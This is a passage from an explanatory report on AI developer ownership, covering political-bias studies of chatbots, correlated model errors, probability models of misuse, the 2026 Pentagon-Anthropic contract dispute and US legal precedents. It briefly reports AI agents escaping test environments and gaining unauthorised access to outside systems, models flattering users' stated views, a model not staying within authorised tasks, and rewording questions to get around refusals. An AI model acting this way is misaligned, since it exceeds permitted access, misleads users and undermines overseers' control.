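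Koch and Posztos also looked for favouritism towards Musk's allies. The biographies of 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races. The gap is well within the margin of error, though the groups are too small to rule out slight favouritism. The classifier cannot fully distinguish describing a conservative position from supporting it. Nobody had other companies' models write the same biographies, so the study cannot show whether the exaggeration is specific to xAI.

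### Political answers in 2026

The *Washington Post* asked six models political questions in 2026 and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then judged whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the results:

| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
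|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

These percentages fit a test of 30 questions. If the test had 30 questions, Grok's apparent lean to the left comes from 12 left-leaning answers against 10 right-leaning ones. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is too large to dismiss as a difference of a few answers. But the 30-word limit may have encouraged one-sided answers, and another reporter might have scored some of them differently.

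Arya's results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that models share their owners' views. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built the model on conservative principles, yet half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. DeepSeek's results on these American questions were also close to OpenAI's, although the companies have different owners and are based in different countries. Grok, however, took a purely right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matched Musk's. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes this as a sign that someone intervened on that subject, but the answers alone cannot prove it.

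Before the 2026 midterm elections, the research studio Convovo found a much larger difference between Grok and GPT. It had newer versions of both models name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 races. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92 percent of its answers, while GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97 percent. The two models chose the same candidate in fewer than one race in ten.

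Much of Grok's preference for Republicans seems to have come from web searches. With searching turned off in a sample of 30 races, Grok made no choice in 27 and recommended Democrats in the other three, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. GPT still chose Democrats in 24 of the races, which suggests that its preference came from training. Grok's searches focused more on immigration, taxes and crime, while GPT's focused more on healthcare and abortion. Grok often cited conservative voter guides and posts on X, which has the same owner as Grok.

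OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the service for software developers and had insisted on a recommendation, whereas the ordinary ChatGPT app declined to give one. The ordinary Grok app also declined. Tapan Parikh, who led the study, said simple changes to the question could get around these refusals. The test is good evidence that the models have different political tendencies, but it does not show how often ordinary users encounter them.

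### Similar wording

Several studies of non-political questions have found much less difference between companies. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. They converted each answer into a long list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. For two answers with vectors *a* and *b*, they calculated the cosine similarity:

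(*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 means the vectors representing the answers point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

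Unrelated answers scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but that comparison makes the similarity look more surprising than it is, because two descriptions of iPhone cases naturally have more in common than a description and a poem. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead examined answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Half of those pairs scored above roughly 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some unusual similarity remained.

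This similarity also persists in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80 percent of the answers compared time to a river. The models also produced many other metaphors, and changing the prompt made the answers more varied. Neither study compared the models with people, who might often choose a river too. Wenger and Kenett compared models with people on other creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

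These studies are better evidence that AI systems write alike than that they share political views, because a high similarity score does not prove that two answers express the same opinion. An essay for a carbon tax and one against it might score as similar because both would discuss prices, emissions and households.

### Shared mistakes

Researchers can also compare models by checking whether they make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct and three incorrect options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

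Random choice is a low standard, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one attracts 70 percent of mistaken answers and the other two attract 15 percent each. Two models that err independently would then agree more than half the time:

0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.535

The comparison between companies does not have this problem. Other things being equal, models from the same company agreed on errors only 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. In a second set of 349 models, the difference was about 7 points. Accuracy mattered more than company in the first set, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. Many of these models date from before 2025, so the figures may not hold today, but they show that separate companies had not produced very independent models.

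Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewing the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants received no interviews. If the rankings had been random and independent, only 0.3 percent would have received none (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). Some of this overlap is reasonable, because good judges should often agree about a weak applicant. But an applicant whom one model underrates is less likely to be rated fairly by another company's model than the number of companies suggests.

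### Why separate companies converge

Developers can collect the same public web pages, so their models learn from many of the same articles and arguments. Those pages increasingly include text that other chatbots wrote, and some developers deliberately train on a competitor's answers. The Decoder suggests that Grok's left-leaning answers could come from one of these sources. Selling a developer to someone with different politics would not change what its model has already learned.

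Ratings can also make models alike. Developers may hire raters through the same contractors, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. Timoneda tested whether models agree with users on a harmless subject, pineapple on pizza, and all six companies' models moved towards the user's stated taste. Automated raters may narrow the range of answers further. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each example and found that AI models predicted the ratings less well when people disagreed with one another. A developer that relies on AI raters may therefore train its model to avoid good answers that only some people like.

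Competition also pushes developers toward similar answers. They advertise their scores on the same benchmarks and sell to many of the same businesses, which want reliable software that will not offend their customers. As in Peter Steiner's model of radio stations, several companies may each do best by serving the same large group.

It is not clear how much each of these causes contributes. Jiang and colleagues named shared data and AI-written text only as possibilities, because companies keep the details of their training secret. An ownership rule would leave most of these pressures in place, although an owner willing to lose money could resist some of them.

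### Which subjects divide the models

Most of the evidence that AI systems answer differently comes from political questions, while studies finding similar answers mostly used creative writing and exam questions. Owners might therefore affect answers on a few charged subjects and have very little effect elsewhere. Timoneda offers the best test of this because he asked the same six systems about several kinds of subject, in 7,500 conversations. The systems came from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek.

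When users had revealed nothing about themselves, the six systems differed mainly in whether they would answer. All six accepted the scientific consensus on climate change and condemned Nazism. Only OpenAI's system usually took a position on whether abortion should be legal, and it leaned towards legality. The other five declined to take a position at least 98 percent of the time.

Larger differences appeared once users had expressed political views. On abortion, OpenAI's system gave firmly pro-choice answers to strongly liberal users and answers that averaged near the middle to strongly conservative users. Anthropic's Claude took a position 35 percent of the time with strongly conservative users and 3 percent of the time with others. Google's open model, Gemma, refused to take a position with any user. On climate change, Grok's average fell from 9.6 out of 10 for anonymous users to 6.8 for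 strong sceptics, while four of the other systems stayed above 9.8.

However, models from different companies sometimes give similar answers on charged subjects. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and xAI's Grok 4.3 both leaned towards Ukraine in its war with Russia, but differed more on Israel and the Palestinians.

The idea is therefore roughly right, but differences depend not only on the subject but also on what users reveal about themselves and whether they demand that the model choose. These differences may matter most when users don't ask for an opinion. If someone asks which issues are important in an election, one model's answer could give more attention to healthcare and another's to immigration, without either making a false or openly partisan claim.

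### A proper test of ownership

None of these studies measured the same developer's models before and after a change of control, as researchers did with Sinclair's television stations. xAI's merger with SpaceX in February 2026 does not provide such a test, because Musk controlled both companies. A model's answers may also change without a change of control. Google's founders kept control throughout the period in which Gemini went from the most progressive large American model in the 2024 study to the most balanced in the *Washington Post* test, though the two tests differed.

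To test whether a sale changes an AI system's answers, researchers would need to save answers before the sale was announced. xAI no longer offers Grok 3, so Timoneda could compare the two versions of Grok only because he had kept his old conversations. Testing several versions before the sale would show how much the answers normally change from one version to the next. Researchers would also need to test other developers' systems at the same times, as Martin and McCrain did with the rivals of the stations Sinclair bought.

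The questions should cover both ordinary and controversial subjects, in several wordings and languages. *Templated or fully synthetic?* found that neutral questions built from a template produced answers that expressed more urgency about climate change than questions written by an AI model did. Some test users should reveal their politics. Researchers should count refusals separately from moderate answers.

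Researchers could find out how a new owner had changed a model's answers by running it with and without its system prompt and web search. If the difference disappeared without the new prompt, the owner had probably changed the instructions and not the training, and later owners could reverse that quickly. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect ideological bias, used Grok 4's real system prompt as its neutral baseline.

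As with the takeovers of news outlets, a test of one sale would show only what that buyer did.

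## Would several independent owners prevent the misuse of powerful AI?

People can use AI models to take actions as well as to get answers. A government could use one to find its critics by searching millions of private messages, and a developer's managers could use one to break into a competitor's computers. Supporters of dispersed control hope that if several independent owners have such models, some will refuse to take part in misuse and others will expose or resist it. How well this works depends on how many developers' help the abuser needs.

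### One willing developer, or all of them

Suppose an official asks AI developers for help with something abusive, and each one refuses with a probability of 0.8, whatever the others do. If there is only one developer, the official has a 20 percent chance of getting help. If there are four and any one of them will do:

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59 percent

If the plan requires all four to take part:

0.2⁴ = 0.16 percent

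Some plans fall in between:

| Developers needed, out of four | Chance that enough agree |
|---|---|
| One | 59% |
| Two | 18% |
| Three | 2.7% |
| Four | 0.16% |

If each developer independently refuses to take part in an abuse 80 percent of the time, replacing one developer with four raises the risk of an abuse that needs only one willing developer from 20 to 59 percent. But it makes an abuse that needs all of them 125 times less likely. To bring the 59 percent risk back to 20 percent, each of the four would have to refuse about 95 percent of the time.

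For most tasks, a customer needs only one developer's model. A security service can analyse intercepted messages with any sufficiently capable model, and a criminal needs only one that will write malicious software. Open-weight models add to the risk of misuse, because a user can retrain a copy to refuse less often and the developer cannot take the copy back.

An abuse that depends on keeping something from people usually needs every developer to cooperate. If officials wanted chatbots to hide evidence that a minister took bribes, one developer that refused could spoil the plan, as one independent newspaper could in Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat's model. The same is true of trying to deny a critic any use of AI, or to keep secret a security flaw that every leading model can find.

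A developer's leaders might also misuse their own models, perhaps to seize political power. With four developers, more people are in a position to try, but each would face three rivals with strong models of their own. Suppose the leader of a lone developer has a 20 percent chance of trying and succeeds half the time, which makes the overall risk 10 percent. If there are four developers whose leaders are equally likely to try, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the risk is:

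1 − (1 − 0.2*s*)⁴

This is below 10 percent only if *s* is below about 13 percent. The rivals would have to cut an attempt's chance of success from 50 to about 13 percent just to offset the larger number of people who might make one. That is plausible if the developers' models are about equally capable, but less so if one developer has a long lead.

All these figures assume that developers decide independently. In practice, they share customers, investors, suppliers and often a government. Suppose that half the time, some common pressure leads all four to give the same answer, with the same 80 percent chance of a refusal, and the rest of the time they decide separately:

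One developer needed: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 59% ≈ 40 percent

All four needed: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.16% ≈ 10 percent

The common pressure makes four developers behave more like one. It lowers the risk of an abuse that needs only one of them, but makes an abuse that needs all four more than 60 times as likely as before.

Developers may also be influenced by what happens to one another. If the official punishes the first one to refuse, and each of the other three then refuses with a probability of only 0.5, the chance of finding a willing developer rises to 90 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.5³).

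### One project or several

Some researchers have asked whether the United States and its allies should merge their AI developers into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that it is very unclear whether a merger would do more good than harm. Its best guess is that a merger would be harmful because of the resulting concentration of power.

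Merging AI developers into a single project would remove rivals that have both the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. For example, the project's leaders might secretly train a model to be loyal to them personally, and few outsiders would be able to tell. A single project would also face less pressure to sell its best models. Competing developers have to keep offering better products, so the rest of society gets more of the abilities the developers have. A single project would probably also work more closely with the US government, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

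A government could try to recreate some of these protections within a single project. It could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Forethought doubts that these limits would last, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival".

One developer's disclosure can lead another to find problems of its own, as a small example from the summer of 2026 shows. After OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and reached outside systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A single project might have investigated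 just as thoroughly, but it would have had no competitor's mistake to learn from.

The risk of theft is one of the better arguments for a single project. A thief needs to copy only one developer's model to get a powerful system. If each of four developers had an independent 10 percent chance of losing its best model in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 34 percent (1 − 0.9⁴). A single project would be safer if its risk were below that. It could spend more on security and get more help from intelligence agencies, but it would also be a more tempting target. Forethought thinks a very large project might have more weak points than several small ones, because the number of staff and buildings to protect grows with a project's size. A government could also require every developer to meet a high security standard without merging them.

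Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is more favourable to a merger. He proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would jointly train the most advanced models at heavily guarded sites. He argues that this would be more secure, more legitimate and less open to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or by one country. At the time, he judged that no AI company's security was likely to stop organised cybercriminals or a malicious employee.

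Belfield's partnership need not give one person control. If four governments each had a veto over how the project used its models, all four would have to consent to an abuse, which is the 0.16 percent case. Models could also be stolen from fewer places. In principle, this combines the main advantages of several owners and of one project. But if most of the computers were in the United States, an American president might override the other governments. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* recognises this danger and favours a project with a monopoly on AGI only if the arrangement also makes it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

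Competition can also lead developers to neglect safety to release a model first. Forethought points out that they may compete on safety too, by examining one another's models or publishing safety research to look more responsible, and that regulation could limit the worst effects of a race. A merger might not ease the race with China, since China might respond by combining its own developers or trying harder to steal American models. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay that deliberately presents only the worries about a single project, concedes that having several projects may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

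### The Pentagon looks for a willing supplier

In 2026, the US Defense Department tested whether AI developers would refuse a powerful customer. It had hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI the previous summer, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). Different people controlled each company.

In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to drop these limits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

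The two sides disagreed about whether the request was abusive. Hegseth later compared Anthropic's position to "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at", quoted in The Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*. In his view, elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses a tool, and a private supplier should not have a veto. Amodei argued that the law had gaps and that officials could carry out mass surveillance with commercially available data, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. Someone who wants dispersed control could find both arguments persuasive, because neither side wanted the other to have the final say.

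The Pentagon quickly found an alternative. On 27 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement for classified work. By May, eight companies had agreed to provide AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). They included Google and xAI's owner, SpaceX. Google signed even though hundreds of its employees had urged it that week to reject classified work.

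Three of the original four suppliers therefore accepted. If each had independently had an 80 percent chance of refusing, the chance of three or more accepting would have been less than 3 percent. Either those three were much more willing than the example assumes, perhaps because they did not consider the request abusive, or the suppliers' decisions were linked.

Anthropic's refusal may still have affected the terms other suppliers got. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three uses the company does not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. At least one other supplier's contract required human oversight when AI systems act autonomously on missions, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). If these limits are effective, the Pentagon accepted some limits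 from other suppliers that it had refused to accept from Anthropic.

But outsiders cannot check whether they are. The Intercept (2026) noted that OpenAI offered no proof of its claims, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's assurances about surveillance misleading at best. The Pentagon had also wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", according to records described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). A model can refuse a request that the contract allows, so reducing its built-in refusals removes one more obstacle to misuse.

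### What a refusal cost

The government did more than change suppliers. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries. According to *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026), Hegseth also declared that no Pentagon contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google are Pentagon contractors, so fully enforcing the ban could have cut off much of Anthropic's computing power.

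A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures in March. In August, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she ruled that the designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. But the Pentagon had also excluded Claude under a separate procurement law, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that exclusion 2–1 on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to block authorised military work.

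The ruling covers only work for the Defense Department. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it.

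Technology companies supported Anthropic's lawsuit, and OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. Their support fits the hope that rivals will resist an abuse of power, although OpenAI also took over work that Anthropic had lost.

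Having several suppliers made it easier for the Pentagon to punish one of them. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that when one partner did not want to work on the department's terms, officials made sure they had "multiple different providers". If Anthropic had been the only capable developer, the Pentagon would have had to compromise, go without or force it to comply. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production. Competition made Anthropic's refusal less effective, but it also gave the government less reason to override that refusal by force.

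Independent control also made it easier for Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon. Amazon, Google and Nvidia all own shares in Anthropic and signed agreements with the Pentagon, but Anthropic kept its restrictions. A developer fully controlled by one of these companies might have given in to protect its parent's other government business. Independent control could not, however, stop the Pentagon from turning to other developers.

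### Slowing down alone

Restraint, like some abuses, can require every developer to cooperate. If four developers each independently have an 80 percent chance of agreeing to delay a risky kind of model, the chance that all of them agree is 41 percent. With eight developers, it is 17 percent. Having many owners therefore makes it harder to arrange a pause, for the same reason that it makes information harder to suppress.

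Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it changed this policy so that it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. An ownership rule that created several equally strong developers would make that condition harder to meet.

Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September, the leaders of the largest developers said AI was advancing too quickly and none of them could slow it down alone. These leaders had an interest in saying this, since it made continuing sound necessary. But their financial commitments are real, as Anthropic's computing contracts show.

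Events in the same month showed that competition can also encourage smaller safety measures. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's, and Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. A developer can match such a pledge without falling behind, but it can't do so with a long pause. The evaluators can also only look and warn, not stop a release.

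OpenAI did hold back a model that autumn, shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorised tasks. This is evidence that competition does not always force developers to release whatever they have. But the decision did not bind other developers, and Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, within days. Google's announcement was not necessarily reckless, since a fault in OpenAI's model is no reason to delay a different one. Still, if OpenAI had found a danger common to all models of that strength, its decision would have protected the public only until a competitor released one.

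### An antitrust waiver for safety

Amodei proposes to address this problem with a narrow antitrust waiver, which would let competing developers coordinate on safety without risking accusations of illegal collusion. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have questioned whether the waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

Developers can probably do some joint work without a waiver. Publishing a shared test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon, for example, does not limit what anyone sells. An agreement to delay new models is riskier, because competitors who agree to hold back products may be able to charge more for the ones they already sell. Customers would lose from such a deal if the danger was small, even if the developers believed it was large.

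The smaller companies' worry is also reasonable. Suppose the leading developers agreed that nobody should release a model without $50 million of safety tests. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25% of its revenue on the tests, while one with $100 million would spend half. If cloud companies refused to serve any developer that skipped the tests, the standard could shut out newcomers much as the Associated Press's by-laws did. The danger might justify the cost, but the established developers should not be the only ones to decide.

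A waiver would also change the odds in the refusal example. If four developers could bind themselves to the same limits on military use, an official could no longer go from one to the next until one agreed. The chance of finding a willing developer would fall from 59 percent towards the 20 percent for a single developer. OpenAI moved towards shared limits when it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. However, American courts may treat an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer as an illegal boycott, and the Pentagon would object to such an agreement.

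The same coordination would make it easier to suppress information, because officials could pressure one joint body instead of four separate companies. The chance of an abuse that requires all four companies would rise from 0.16 percent towards 20 percent. A waiver would be safer if it covered only specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and excluded any agreement about prices or political content. Lawmakers could also open the agreements to small developers, publish them, and let the waiver expire unless Congress renewed it.

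Congress could avoid the need for a waiver by setting the safety rules itself. Developers would not have to agree, so having more owners would not make the rules harder to adopt, though it would make them harder to supervise. Such rules would work best against dangers that the government wants to prevent, and would offer much less protection when the government is the customer asking for the restrictions to be removed.

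## Would ownership rules survive the courts and the government of the day?

American courts have been most willing to uphold ownership rules for broadcasters, because broadcasters need a government licence to use the airwaves. AI developers need no such licence, so rules about who may own them would need a different legal basis. The rules would also have to keep working when the government changes. For example, the United States limited how many television viewers one owner could reach until August 2026, when the FCC repealed the limit and began to judge large mergers one at a time.

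### Scarce airwaves

Two stations that use the same frequency in the same town interfere with each other, so the government has to decide who may broadcast. In *FCC v. National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that nobody therefore has a right to a broadcasting licence comparable to the right to publish a newspaper, so the FCC's limits on owning both a newspaper and a station only had to be a reasonable way of serving the public interest.

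Newspapers have much stronger protection. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court struck down a Florida law that made papers print replies from candidates they had criticised. Supporters argued that a few owners had come to dominate the press, but the justices did not accept this as a reason to dictate what a paper prints.

For cable television, courts use a test called intermediate scrutiny. The government must show that a rule serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech, and that it does not restrict much more speech than necessary. The FCC failed this test when it barred any cable company from serving more than 30 percent of the country's pay-television subscribers. It had calculated the limit in three steps:

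1. A new channel needed about 15 million subscribers to survive, or close to 20 percent of the market.
2. It could expect to reach only about half of the subscribers of the companies open to carrying it, so those companies had to serve 40 percent of the market.
3. If the two largest companies both refused to carry the channel, they could serve no more than the other 60 percent between them, or 30 percent each.

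In *Time Warner Entertainment Co. v. FCC* (2001), the D.C. Circuit found that the FCC had no real evidence for its assumption that two cable companies would act together against a channel. If only one company refused to carry the channel, the same arithmetic would justify a limit of 60 percent. The judges also doubted that adding one more independent company, when there were already many, was important enough to justify restricting speech. The FCC later adopted the 30 percent limit again, and the court threw it out in 2009, partly because satellite television had given channels another way to reach viewers.

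A law that stopped a frontier developer from serving more than 30 percent of chatbot users could fail in the same way. Lawmakers would need evidence of what goes wrong above 30 percent and would have to explain why open-weight models do not already give people an alternative.

Courts demand less evidence when a dispute concerns an agency's judgment rather than free speech. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously let the FCC loosen several ownership rules, although the agency had little data on how this would affect women and minority owners. The FCC had to act reasonably and explain its decision, but it did not have to commission its own studies. This lower standard makes it as much easier for a government to abolish ownership limits as to impose them.

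Even so, an agency can lose in court if it keeps an old limit without a good reason. In *Zimmer Radio of Mid-Missouri, Inc. v. FCC* (2025), the Eighth Circuit found that the FCC had arbitrarily kept a ban on owning two of the four highest-rated television stations in a market.

### Whether a model's answers are speech

A court would examine an AI ownership rule more closely if it regarded a model's answers as the developer's speech. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives developers an argument for that view. The Supreme Court's majority reasoned that a social media company expresses itself when it selects and ranks other people's posts according to its own standards. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly train their models to follow principles that the companies publish. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that First Amendment protection might be weaker if a company let an AI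 system make the decisions about posts.

In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, considered the question more directly in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the maker of the Character.ai chatbot after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked with it extensively. Conway let most of the case proceed and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company argue that its users had a right to receive the output. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the decision. Other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's provisional view.

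An ownership rule could survive even if AI answers are speech. The Associated Press had to obey the same competition law as other businesses, and so would AI developers. Laws that single out publishers are more vulnerable. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink because it applied only to the press and exempted small users, which left a few large newspapers paying nearly all of it.

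Senator Bernie Sanders's tax would also single out one industry and exempt its smaller companies. But it would cover chip and robot makers too, so it is harder to describe as a tax on speech.

### Security and balance as reasons for a forced sale

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows that Congress can force the sale of a major source of information on national security grounds. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the law raised a free-speech issue, and applied intermediate scrutiny. It upheld the law because the Chinese government might be able to obtain the data TikTok collected on about 170 million American users. Congress had also feared that China would secretly influence which videos people saw, but the justices did not rely on that reason. They stressed that their decision was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate analysis.

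A forced sale would therefore have a good chance of surviving in court if a hostile government controlled an American frontier developer. It would be harder to defend if the owner were American. If Congress feared that thieves would steal Google's Gemini models, for example, it would have to explain why Google should have to sell them instead of guarding them better.

A law that forced a sale to balance political opinions would probably fail in court. The laws in *Moody* came from Texas and Florida, where politicians accused social media companies of suppressing conservative posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts for more analysis, but the majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". A law that made OpenAI sell ChatGPT because its answers leaned left would have that aim.

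Congress could instead try to increase the number of independent sources without considering their opinions. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a case about cable television, the Supreme Court accepted "a multiplicity of information sources" as a very important public purpose. The legality of a forced sale might therefore depend on why Congress ordered it. Even a law meant to increase the number of sources would need evidence that separating the companies would give the public more independent ones. The similarities between different companies' models would help the developer's lawyers argue that it would not, at least on subjects outside politics.

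### Paying a tax in shares

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Sanders's bill would halve existing shareholders' stakes and pay them nothing. But it describes the transfer as a tax, and courts do not normally treat taxes as takings.

If a court called the transfer to the fund a taking, the government could owe shareholders trillions of dollars. Shareholders of a developer worth $1 trillion would lose $500 billion when the fund received half of the company, and the government would owe them about that much. Sanders's office valued the whole fund at $7 trillion, so compensation for all the companies would cost roughly as much as the federal government spends in a year.

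The shareholders' best precedent is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The government had required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent in one year and 30 percent in the next, to support the price of raisins. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking, even though a limit on how many raisins growers could sell might have cost them just as much. AI shareholders could argue that their companies' shares are also property the government wants to keep and use. The government could reply that nobody would have to hand over an existing share, because the company would issue new ones, and that Congress was using its power to tax.

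The tax could also break another constitutional rule, which requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax, such as a tax on owning property, among the states by population. This requirement makes such taxes almost impossible to run. It doesn't apply to a tax on an activity, and Sanders's bill presents its tax as one on doing AI business. But a tax that always equals half of the company closely resembles a tax on property. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on certain foreign companies' undistributed profits but said it was not deciding whether Congress could tax holdings or wealth.

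A forced sale is easier to defend because the owner is paid. For roughly this reason, the D.C. Circuit rejected TikTok's argument that the divestiture law was a taking. Buyers may offer less if they know the seller has a deadline, but a low price is much less of a legal problem than no payment.

### The television cap

For 85 years, the FCC and Congress argued over how much of American television one owner could control. The limits changed as follows, according to Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, and a published draft of the repeal order, the FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026):

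| Year | Most that one owner could hold | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 3 stations | FCC |
| 1944 | 5 stations | FCC |
| 1954 | 7 stations | FCC |
| 1985 | 12 stations reaching 25% of households | FCC, after Congress blocked its plan to phase out the limit |
| 1996 | Stations reaching 35% of households | Congress |
| 2003 | 45% | FCC |
| 2004 | 39% | Congress |
| 2026 | No national limit | FCC |

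The 39 percent cap allowed a company with only UHF stations to reach 78 percent of households. From 1985, the FCC counted only half of the households in a UHF station's market toward its owner's total, because UHF signals did not carry as far. Digital broadcasting later removed the reason for this discount, but the discount stayed in the rules.

On 6 August 2026, the FCC voted two to one to abolish the cap. Chairman Brendan Carr and Olivia Trusty, both Republicans, outvoted Anna Gomez, the only Democrat. The agency now decides case by case whether a merger that would have broken the cap serves the public interest. A separate rule still limits how many stations a company may own in one local market.

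### Whether the FCC could repeal it

The legal dispute is over whether Congress wrote the cap into law in 2004 or only told the FCC to put it in the agency's own rules. Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, relies on a 2002 decision in which the D.C. Circuit called the earlier 35 percent cap "only the starting point" for the FCC to assess further change. He also notes that under President Obama the agency claimed the power to modify the cap. The 2004 law, like the 1996 law, told the FCC to "modify its rules", and an agency can usually change its rules again later.

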